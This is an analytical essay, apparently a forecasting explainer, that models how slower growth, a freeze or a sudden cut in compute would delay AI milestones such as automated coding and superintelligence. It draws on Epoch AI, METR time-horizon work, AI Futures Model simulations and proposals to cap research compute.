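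Lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. When Epoch AI made its forecast, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035. Adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years. The forecast delay is longer because delays accumulate from stage to stage. On the slower path, compute grows about 1.5-fold a year on average.

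These estimates are rough. The article gives the added lead time per tenfold increase as a year in one place and eight months in another, and says it could be four months. Companies can also build faster than usual. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes up to two years.

*Slowdown After 2028* similarly predicts that the compute used in training runs will grow three to four times more slowly than now unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Another scale-up as large as the one since ChatGPT, which took about six years, would then take 20 to 25 years.

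Spending hasn't slowed yet. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to raise capital spending by 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, and by another 60% in 2027. The 2026 increase is close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI started from, and the 2027 increase is closer to its slower path. The comparison is loose because these companies' budgets aren't the same as OpenAI's stock of compute.

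Spending growth also overstates how many more servers the companies are getting. TrendForce expects shipments of AI servers to rise by only 32% in 2026 and 36% in 2027, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *九大CSP廠今年資本支出躍進* (2026). TrendForce raised its 2027 spending forecast because of higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers who want payment in advance. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to grow 81% in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026). If both firms are right, the average server will cost about a third more in 2027. Part of the increase pays for faster chips and part for more expensive memory, so neither shipments nor spending is a good measure of growth in compute.

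Money for more computing power could run short. Five of the largest technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. But none of the 180 technology executives that PYMNTS surveyed at large US companies planned to cut their AI budgets.

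The stock of chips keeps growing even if spending stops growing. Suppose companies had doubled their purchases every year and then held them flat. Ignoring retired chips, their stock would still grow by a half in the first year, a third in the second and a quarter in the third. The stock would stop growing only if purchases fell to the level needed to replace old chips. A complete freeze is therefore more likely to come from a disruption to supply or from a law than from flat spending. The ban on new data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for would slow growth but might not stop it, because owners could still put better chips in existing buildings.

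### Growth in proportion to compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model a gradual slowdown in compute growth. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially. They conclude that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's.

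In the notation used here, with H for the time horizon, their model is

H = F(S × T)
g = C^λ / S^β

The first equation makes the horizon depend only on effective compute. The second is the usual law of motion for software, except that experiment compute is the only input to research.

If experiment compute grows steadily, software growth settles at the rate where S^β rises as fast as C^λ. That rate is λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. Let γ be the percentage increase in the horizon for each 1% increase in effective compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate c, then

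growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × c

In the brackets, the 1 represents larger training runs and λ/β represents better software. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, γ must have been constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so each 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by about 0.9%. If compute growth slowed from 3.8-fold a year to about 1.95-fold, half the logarithmic rate, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

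This result depends on leaving labour out of the second equation. In the model, adding a million AI researchers would not speed up a company's software progress. The model therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They say it applies only if compute is nearly the whole bottleneck, or until an explosion begins, so it is not evidence that slower compute growth would prevent one.

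An appendix adds human researchers with a Cobb-Douglas formula. If compute growth halves while staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix appears to swap the two exponents, giving labour the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. Swapping them back gives a fall of about 47%, a small difference. Leaving out AI workers matters more, because their numbers could grow much faster than 1.6-fold a year.

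### What the model families show

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

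If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, which isn't the most efficient use of compute for every model size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9%, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

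This reasonably supports the first equation, although the evidence comes from only two families. It can't support the second, which describes how algorithms improve, because the test holds algorithms fixed. A model that includes labour could fit the same points equally well.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumes that each dollar will buy more computing power every year, as it has since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

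| Milestone | Returns to compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | constant | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | constant | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | diminishing | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them remains to be made when the slowdown begins. The last row comes from a curve that lets γ fall as compute grows. This curve fits the two families slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and adds five years to the delay for one-week tasks. Thirty data points are too few to choose between such similar fits, so the delays in the first three rows are better read as the low end of a wide range.

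If compute stops growing completely, so that c is zero, the proportional formula gives no growth in the horizon, even though software would keep improving under the law of motion. This is because the formula describes the rate at which progress eventually settles. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition to that rate because compute has been growing so fast that software adjusts within months.

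That shortcut fails as compute growth approaches zero. If λ is 1 and compute grows 3.7-fold a year, software's growth rate moves halfway to its new value in about six months. This takes about a year if compute's growth rate is half as high, and about five years if it is a tenth as high.

### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

The AI Futures Model tracks this adjustment year by year. Its main milestone before takeoff is the automated coder, which AI Futures Project defines as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table shows runs with Kokotajlo's parameters in which experiment and training compute both stop growing.

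| Growth in compute stops | Automated coder | From automated coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

If compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the remaining progress towards an automated coder takes about four times as long. If it stops two years later, that progress takes about 2.2 years instead of 1.2, which is less than twice as long. The 2029 freeze also makes takeoff three times as long, even though AI has automated coding by the time takeoff begins, because the normal forecast assumes that the company keeps adding chips throughout. The real gap may be somewhat larger, since the model leaves out AI's help with designing better hardware.

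The timing of a compute freeze matters so much because a freeze takes away only future chips, so research falls behind gradually. A company that needs one more year of progress makes most of that progress before the loss becomes serious.

By 2029 the company would also have two more years of progress and a much larger stock of chips, and it would keep both. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the forecasters expect that growth to slow to about twofold a year by 2030, so the stock in 2029 could be six to nine times as large as in 2027.

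### Working out the slowdown in software

To estimate the delay, a forecaster first needs the share of growth in research effort that came from experiment compute. The AI Futures Model's survey-based estimate is that multiplying compute by 10 multiplies research effort by 2.5. A generous estimate for human labour is that multiplying it by 100 multiplies research effort by 3.

If compute grows two- to threefold a year, it multiplies effort by about 1.3 to 1.55 each year. If staff grows 1.5- to twofold, it multiplies effort by about 1.1 to 1.2. Taking 1.4 and 1.15 as typical values, compute's share is

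log 1.4 / (log 1.4 + log 1.15) = 0.7

and the total growth rate of effort, a, is 0.476 a year in natural logarithms. After a freeze, effort grows at only 0.3 times that rate.

Software growth doesn't drop to 30% immediately. Before the freeze, R and S^β in the law of motion both rise at the rate a, so g is steady. Afterwards R rises at 0.3a while S^β is still rising at a, and software growth begins to fall. That in turn slows the rise in difficulty, until difficulty grows as slowly as effort. If x is software growth relative to its old rate,

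dx/dt = a × x × (0.3 − x)

and, starting from x = 1, the solution is

x = 0.3 / (1 − 0.7e^(−0.3at))

Here t is the number of years since the freeze. The difficulty exponent β doesn't appear because the old growth rate already includes its effect.

A forecast has to include training compute separately. Suppose larger training runs supplied half of the past growth in effective compute and software supplied the other half. When training runs stop getting bigger, the half they supplied disappears immediately. This holds if effective compute is modeled as the product of software efficiency and training compute, rather than as the accumulating flow used for sudden cuts.

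| Years after the freeze | Software growth | Growth in effective compute | Average growth in effective compute since the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | – |
| 1 | 76% | 38% | 43% |
| 3 | 55% | 28% | 36% |
| 5 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| 12 | 34% | 17% | 24% |
| Long run | 30% | 15% | 15% |

All percentages are relative to growth before the freeze. Over 12 years, software grows at about half its old rate on average. The half of progress that came from training is also lost, so overall progress falls to about a quarter of its old pace, which is the fourfold slowdown in the 2027 run.

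The formula reproduces the 2027 run better than the 2029 one. For the 2027 run, with 3.2 years of normal progress remaining, it predicts that an automated coder takes 13.6 years, compared with about 12 in the model. For the 2029 run, with 1.2 years remaining, it predicts 3.5 years, compared with 2.2 in the model. So the gradual loss of experiments explains only part of the difference between the two dates.

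The rest probably comes from things the formula leaves out. By 2029, AI would be doing much more of the research, and this labour could keep growing through better software even without new chips. If AI doubled labour's contribution to growth in effort, software growth would settle at 60% of its old rate instead of 30%. Compute growth would also have slowed by 2029 in the normal forecast, so a freeze would remove less growth. However, coding labour becomes less useful as experiments grow scarce, which would make the slowdown worse.

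### How much the fourfold figure can move

The elasticity affects the result less for a freeze than for a sudden cut, because a freeze takes effect slowly. The next table assumes that compute had been growing threefold a year and staff twofold, and that software supplied half of past progress. Each row fits the same past rate of software growth.

| Compute elasticity ε | Compute's share of growth in effort | Software growth after one year | Average software growth over 12 years | Overall slowdown over 12 years |
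|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 59% | 82% | 57% | 3.5× |
| 0.40 | 73% | 71% | 44% | 4.6× |
| 0.70 | 82% | 59% | 32% | 6.2× |

Even the lowest of these elasticities gives a slowdown of more than threefold, because at least half of the slowdown comes from training runs and doesn't depend on ε. The split between training and software therefore deserves as much attention as the elasticity. In the main calculation, the average slowdown over 12 years would be 5.9-fold if software supplied 35% of past progress, and 3.7-fold if it supplied 55%.

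Algorithms that work better at large scale could make the slowdown worse, because a compute freeze would immediately end the gains from using them in ever larger training runs. If δ, the exponent for this effect, is 0.33, those gains would account for about 45% of a measured software gain of 2.8-fold a year, and the slowdown would be about 7.5-fold instead of fourfold. This adjustment is less certain than the others, but leaving it out means assuming that δ is zero.

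Staffing could also slow when compute does. Whitfill and colleagues point out that the same investment pays for both, so a company that lost its funding for chips would probably hire fewer people. If human labour stopped growing as well and AI didn't replace it, the formula would become

x = 1 / (1 + at)

If compute stopped growing, software growth would fall to 15% of its old rate after 12 years, averaging 33% over that period, and overall progress would be about six times slower. A legal ban on new chips could instead speed up software growth, because companies would still have the money and fewer other ways to spend it.

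A company whose compute had stopped growing could hide this for about a year by moving chips from experiments to training. Epoch AI made a similar point about slower growth, estimating that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. But if final training runs take 9.6% of research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a run five times larger would take 48%, leaving experiments with 58% of their former compute while it lasted. With ε at 0.4, research would then go at 80% of its former speed. A second fivefold increase would need more chips than the company had.

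### Dates that have already moved

The runs above start from a forecast of an automated coder in 2030. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for one from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project. With a mid-2028 date, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come 18 months before the automated coder was due. Under the simple formula, the coder would then arrive 4.7 years after the freeze, in late 2031, a delay of just over three years instead of nine. The 2029 run suggests that AI labour could shorten the delay further.

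How much a compute freeze would slow AI down depends heavily on how close AI already is to automating research. If an automated coder is coming soon, a freeze would probably delay it less, although it could still lengthen the takeoff that follows.

Other assumptions can move the date by more than the freeze does. METR found that one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project has since changed its modelling, so the 2027 and 2029 runs would need repeating before anyone relied on their exact dates. A forecaster should run each set of parameters with and without the freeze and report the spread of delays, because the difference between two median dates may not show cases where the freeze comes too late to matter.

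## Forecasting the effect of a sudden cut in compute

A company that suddenly loses 90% of its research chips would advance about six times more slowly than if it had kept them, according to simulations with a later variant of the AI Futures Model. The 80% interval runs from 3.5 to 8 times slower.

The simulations cut experiments, AI workers and final training runs tenfold each, and leave out the chips that serve customers. They measure how long the company takes to get from one capability milestone to another, and compare this with a company that keeps its chips but can't add any. So the factor of six comes on top of any slowdown caused by compute no longer growing.

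### Adding up effective compute as it is spent

Most takeoff models, including the standard *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy, calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by today's software efficiency. This works reasonably well while growth is smooth. But a cut reduces the rate at which a company uses compute, and the formula includes only the total, so a modeller has to decide how the cut affects the total.

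One choice is to divide the total by ten. Effective compute then drops tenfold immediately, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain it on the smaller budget. This overstates the slowdown, because the company still has the model and can keep training it and use it for research.

The other choice is to keep the total and let it grow more slowly. Software then continues to improve, and the formula applies each new algorithm to all past training, even runs that finished years before its discovery. This understates the slowdown, because a company has to use compute to benefit from a new algorithm, and it now has a tenth as much.

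The variant for sudden cuts avoids both problems by adding up effective compute as the company spends it:

dE/dt = T × S

In this section, T is the rate at which training uses compute, in FLOP per year, not the total used, because a new algorithm improves only the training done after its discovery.

Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute, all at a software efficiency of 1, and is using another 100 a year. Software efficiency doubles over the next year, whether or not compute is cut. Effective compute starts at 100, and the table shows its value at the end of the year.

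| Method | No cut | Tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up compute as it is spent | 244 | 114 |
| Product, past total kept | 400 | 220 |
| Product, past total divided by ten | 400 | 40 |

On a logarithmic scale, the cut makes progress 6.6 times slower under the first method and only 1.8 times slower under the second. Under the third, the company would need almost two years to match the capability of a model it already had.

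### The first drop and the recovery

Let P be the growth rate of effective compute, which is the model's measure of the pace of AI progress:

P = T × S / E

On the day of a tenfold cut in compute, T falls to a tenth of its previous value, while software and the best existing model stay the same. P therefore also falls tenfold, whatever the compute elasticity.

Some of the lost pace then comes back. Software is still improving, though more slowly, and effective compute is now growing more slowly than software. The ratio S/E rises, so each year's training adds proportionally more to the model. If T stays constant after the cut,

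dP/dt = P × (g − P)

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency. P rises as long as it is below g, and levels off when the two are equal.

To see how long this takes, suppose software normally improves tenfold a year, with research effort rising just fast enough to keep that rate steady. Suppose also that the cut reduces research effort to 40% of what it would otherwise be at the same capability, and that the difficulty exponent β is 1.

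| Time after the cut | How many times slower progress is |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 6 months | 7.7 |
| 1 year | 6.5 |
| 2 years | 5.6 |
| 3 years | 5.2 |
| Long run | 5.0 |

Because the first drop is deep, the company would need 5.6 years to make its first year's worth of normal progress, slightly longer than the long-run figure implies.

The slowdown in software growth, by contrast, gets worse over time. Growth falls only 2.5-fold at first, but in the long run the company's software improves five times more slowly than that of a company at the same capability whose compute was not cut. A company with little training compute needs better software to reach any given capability, so it has to find harder improvements.

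### The lasting slowdown

The long-run slowdown, N, depends on the factor k by which training compute falls, the factor m by which research effort falls, and the difficulty exponent β.

Once the pace has levelled off, P equals g, and effective compute is

E = T × S / g

Compare the two companies at the same level of E. The one with fewer chips has k times less training compute and N times slower growth, so for E to match, its software has to be k/N times better. It also has m times less research effort. By the law of motion, g = R / S^β, its software growth is slower by

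N = m × (k/N)^β

and solving for N gives

N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

This is a weighted geometric average of the two losses, with a weight of 1 on research effort and β on training compute. If β is close to zero, better software is easy to find, so the company can make up for its missing training compute and N approaches m. If β is very large, software hardly improves and N approaches k, the full tenfold loss.

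For a tenfold cut, the formula gives:

| Loss of research effort, m | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

The lower value of m is the usual survey-based estimate for today's researchers, and the higher value is the maximum under the AI Futures formula. A forecaster who considered only research effort would predict a slowdown of 2.5 with human researchers, but the smallest figure in the table is 4.

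The constant elasticity assumed here makes m the same at every capability level, so N is too. If ε is the elasticity, m equals k^ε, and the formula becomes

N = k^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

With the model's maximum elasticity of 0.65 and its December 2025 median β of 0.315, a tenfold cut gives a slowdown of about 5.4.

### What the simulations add

The simulations don't assume constant elasticity or start at the long-run pace. With every parameter at its median, they give slowdowns from 5.2 to about 6, depending on the company's capability when the cut comes. The formula gives 5.4, so it is a reasonable shortcut for a cut during takeoff. The two results aren't independent evidence, because both use the same law of motion and nearly the same parameters.

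A compute cut two years before an automated coder arrives slows progress only about fivefold in the median simulation. At that stage people still do much of the work, and their thinking doesn't require compute. Experiments also matter less while coding labour is scarce. If research effort fell about 2.8-fold, as it would today, the formula would give a 3.8-fold slowdown. The simulated slowdown is probably larger because much of the remaining progress happens after AI has taken over coding, when research depends more on compute.

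The modellers attribute most of the width of the 3.5–8 interval to uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. Slower progress from the same research effort implies a higher β. The other important parameter is the elasticity of software progress with respect to experiment compute.

Under the formula, the elasticity seems to matter at least as much. If research effort has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, as in the calculation for a freeze, β is 0.21 if software has been improving tenfold a year and 0.46 if 2.8-fold. With m at 4.5, moving from the faster rate to the slower one raises N only from 5.2 to 5.8. Lowering m from 4.5 to 2.5 at the slower rate lowers N from 5.8 to 3.9.

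β alone also can't explain either end of the interval. N can never be smaller than m, so a slowdown of 3.5 requires an elasticity of at most 0.54. A slowdown of 8 with m at 4.5 requires a β of about 2.6, which would mean software had been improving only 1.2-fold a year. The extreme results probably come from simulations in which several parameters are unusual at once.

### From a slowdown to a date

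Converting the slowdown into years requires a takeoff forecast that holds compute fixed. *AI 2027* forecasts ten months from superhuman coder to superintelligence. A sixfold slowdown would lengthen that to five years, and the 80% interval gives about three to seven years. These figures combine medians from two different models, so they are only a rough guide.

The delay also depends on how much progress remains. If a company needs Y more years on its present chips, a cut that makes progress N times slower adds (N − 1) × Y years. At N = 6, a company 18 months from superintelligence is delayed by seven and a half years, and one five weeks away is delayed by about six months.

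One online commenter reached the same two figures by modelling strikes on data centres that removed 90% of the leading laboratory's present and future compute and damaged the chip supply chain. The estimated delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years for both the United States and China, and it shrank to six months as the strikes moved closer to the date when a superintelligent model would have finished training. The supply chain damage makes this different from a plain tenfold cut, but the delay shrinks for the same reason.

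### Which way the simplifications push

The formula leaves out several things that would make a real cut more damaging or less.

| Simplification | Likely error in the estimated slowdown |
|---|---|
| The company never has to start a new model from scratch | Too small |
| Algorithms work equally well at every scale | Too small |
| Progress starts at its long-run pace, without the deeper first drop | Too small |
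| Research effort depends on experiment compute, not the number of AI workers | Slightly too small |
| The company can't move chips from customers to research | Too large |
| The stock of chips never grows back | Too large |
| The elasticity is the same before and after automation | Too large for an early cut |

The first of these follows from treating all AI development as one continuous training run. Real companies sometimes change a model's architecture and have to restart training from scratch. The modellers therefore think a real tenfold cut would slow progress somewhat more than they estimate.

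How much starting over changes N depends on when companies do it. In the worked example, a new model would take about four months to catch up with the old one at an uncut company, and about 19 months at the cut company once its pace had levelled off. That is about five times as long, which matches the general slowdown, so restarting at the same capability levels wouldn't change N in the long run. N would rise if the cut company had to start over soon after the cut. It would also rise if the company started over every year or two regardless of progress, since it would then restart more often for each step forward.

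Algorithms that need scale could have a larger effect. If their advantage depends on the yearly rate of training compute, with the exponent δ at 0.33, a tenfold cut in training compute has the same effect as a 21-fold cut, and the slowdown rises from 5.4 to 6.5. A company that keeps training its existing model may lose less, because that model has already had most of the training it needs to benefit from such algorithms.

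A company can reduce the slowdown by moving chips from customers to research. Suppose it uses two thirds of its chips for research, loses 90% of its chips, and gives every remaining one to research. Its research compute falls 6.7-fold instead of tenfold, and its research slows by a factor of about 4 instead of 5.4. It would also have no revenue from customers, so it could do this only until its money ran out.

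Moving chips between experiments and training helps much less. With constant elasticities, the best split doesn't depend on how many chips there are, so a company that was already using the best split before the cut would keep the same proportions afterwards.

If the company is free to buy more chips and its stock triples each year, it would recover its old stock in about two years. The sixfold estimate applies when compute stays at the lower level because of a treaty, a law or damage that nobody can repair.

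### Estimates for a fivefold cut

In an online discussion of Josephson's article on whether algorithms can advance without more compute, one commenter estimated that a fivefold cut in compute would make algorithmic progress about two times slower with the same human researchers. The commenter estimated that progress would be about 3.5 times slower if AI did all the research.

The estimate for human researchers comes from a Cobb-Douglas formula in which compute has an exponent of about 0.5, so a fivefold cut in compute slows research by a factor of 5^0.5, or about 2.2. The commenter calculated a slightly lower exponent of 0.43 from the *AI 2027* survey figures, which gives a factor of 2.0.

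With automated researchers, the cut also reduces the number of AI workers, though not how fast each one thinks. Faster workers are more useful than additional ones, so the commenter halved labour's exponent of 0.5 to 0.25 for changes in the number of workers. The two effects together give

5^(0.5 + 0.25) = 3.3

The *AI 2027* figures give almost the same result, with exponents of 0.43 for compute and 0.32 for parallel workers. The commenter rounded up to 3.5 because experiments will probably matter more once AI does all the research, and because a chip shortage might also make the AI workers slower or less capable. If research depended heavily on data from outside the company, the slowdown would be smaller. The commenter doubted this would change much, partly because more AI workers could also gather more data.

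Both figures are values of m and cover only algorithmic progress. They aren't directly comparable with the sixfold slowdown, which also includes the loss of training compute, but the formula for N converts them.

| Who does the research | Algorithmic progress slower by | All AI progress slower by, β = 0.315 | All AI progress slower by, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2× | 2.5× | 3.2× |
| AI | 3.5× | 3.8× | 4.2× |

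The conversion changes the estimate for human researchers more because the cut slows their research only a little, so most of the overall slowdown comes from smaller training runs. At constant elasticity, the estimate for automated researchers would also imply that a tenfold cut in compute slows algorithmic progress sixfold. This matches the simulations' median only by coincidence, since the overall slowdown would then be between 6.8 and 7.7.

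Another online estimate suggests that tripling compute late in a software intelligence explosion would make progress two to three times as fast. If cutting compute had the reverse effect, a tenfold cut would slow progress by a factor of 4 to 10. That range is consistent with the simulations' median but too wide to test them.

### Capping research's share of the chips

Governments or companies could also cut research compute without removing any chips, by limiting the share of compute used for research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would apply to work that makes AI more capable, including experiments, data generation, training, and AI workers who help with any of these.

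In the example company accounts, research takes 64% of compute, so a 15% cap is a 4.3-fold cut. If the company's compute then stayed frozen, the formula would give a slowdown of about 2.9-fold during takeoff. But a cap on the share lets research compute grow along with the company's total. If that total tripled every year, research compute would return to its old level after 16 months. The cap would therefore put the supply of research chips 16 months behind schedule, which is more consistent with a delay of about a year than a lasting 2.9-fold slowdown would be.

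The actual cut in research compute may also differ from the cut on paper. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a rule that would take effect once AI had automated coding. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. The proposal assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

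For a company that had been using 64%, that spillover reduces the cut from 12.8-fold to 6.4-fold. If hardware is frozen, the slowdown falls from a factor of 6.5 to a factor of 3.9. Companies could weaken the rule further by generating training data before it took effect, training on their customers' conversations, or buying AI-generated data from outside companies. AI Futures Project would ban the last two and have auditors check how companies used their chips.

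A constant cut also causes most of its delay early in takeoff, as AI Futures Project points out, although the risks are greater later. In the *AI 2027* forecast, a sixfold slowdown would add two years to the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, but less than ten months to the final step to superintelligence. To add more time at the end, a regulator would have to tighten the limit as AI improved, or restrict something besides compute. One option in the proposal is to bar companies from using an AI model for research until nine months after it finished training, which would slow progress less at first and more as AI became more capable.
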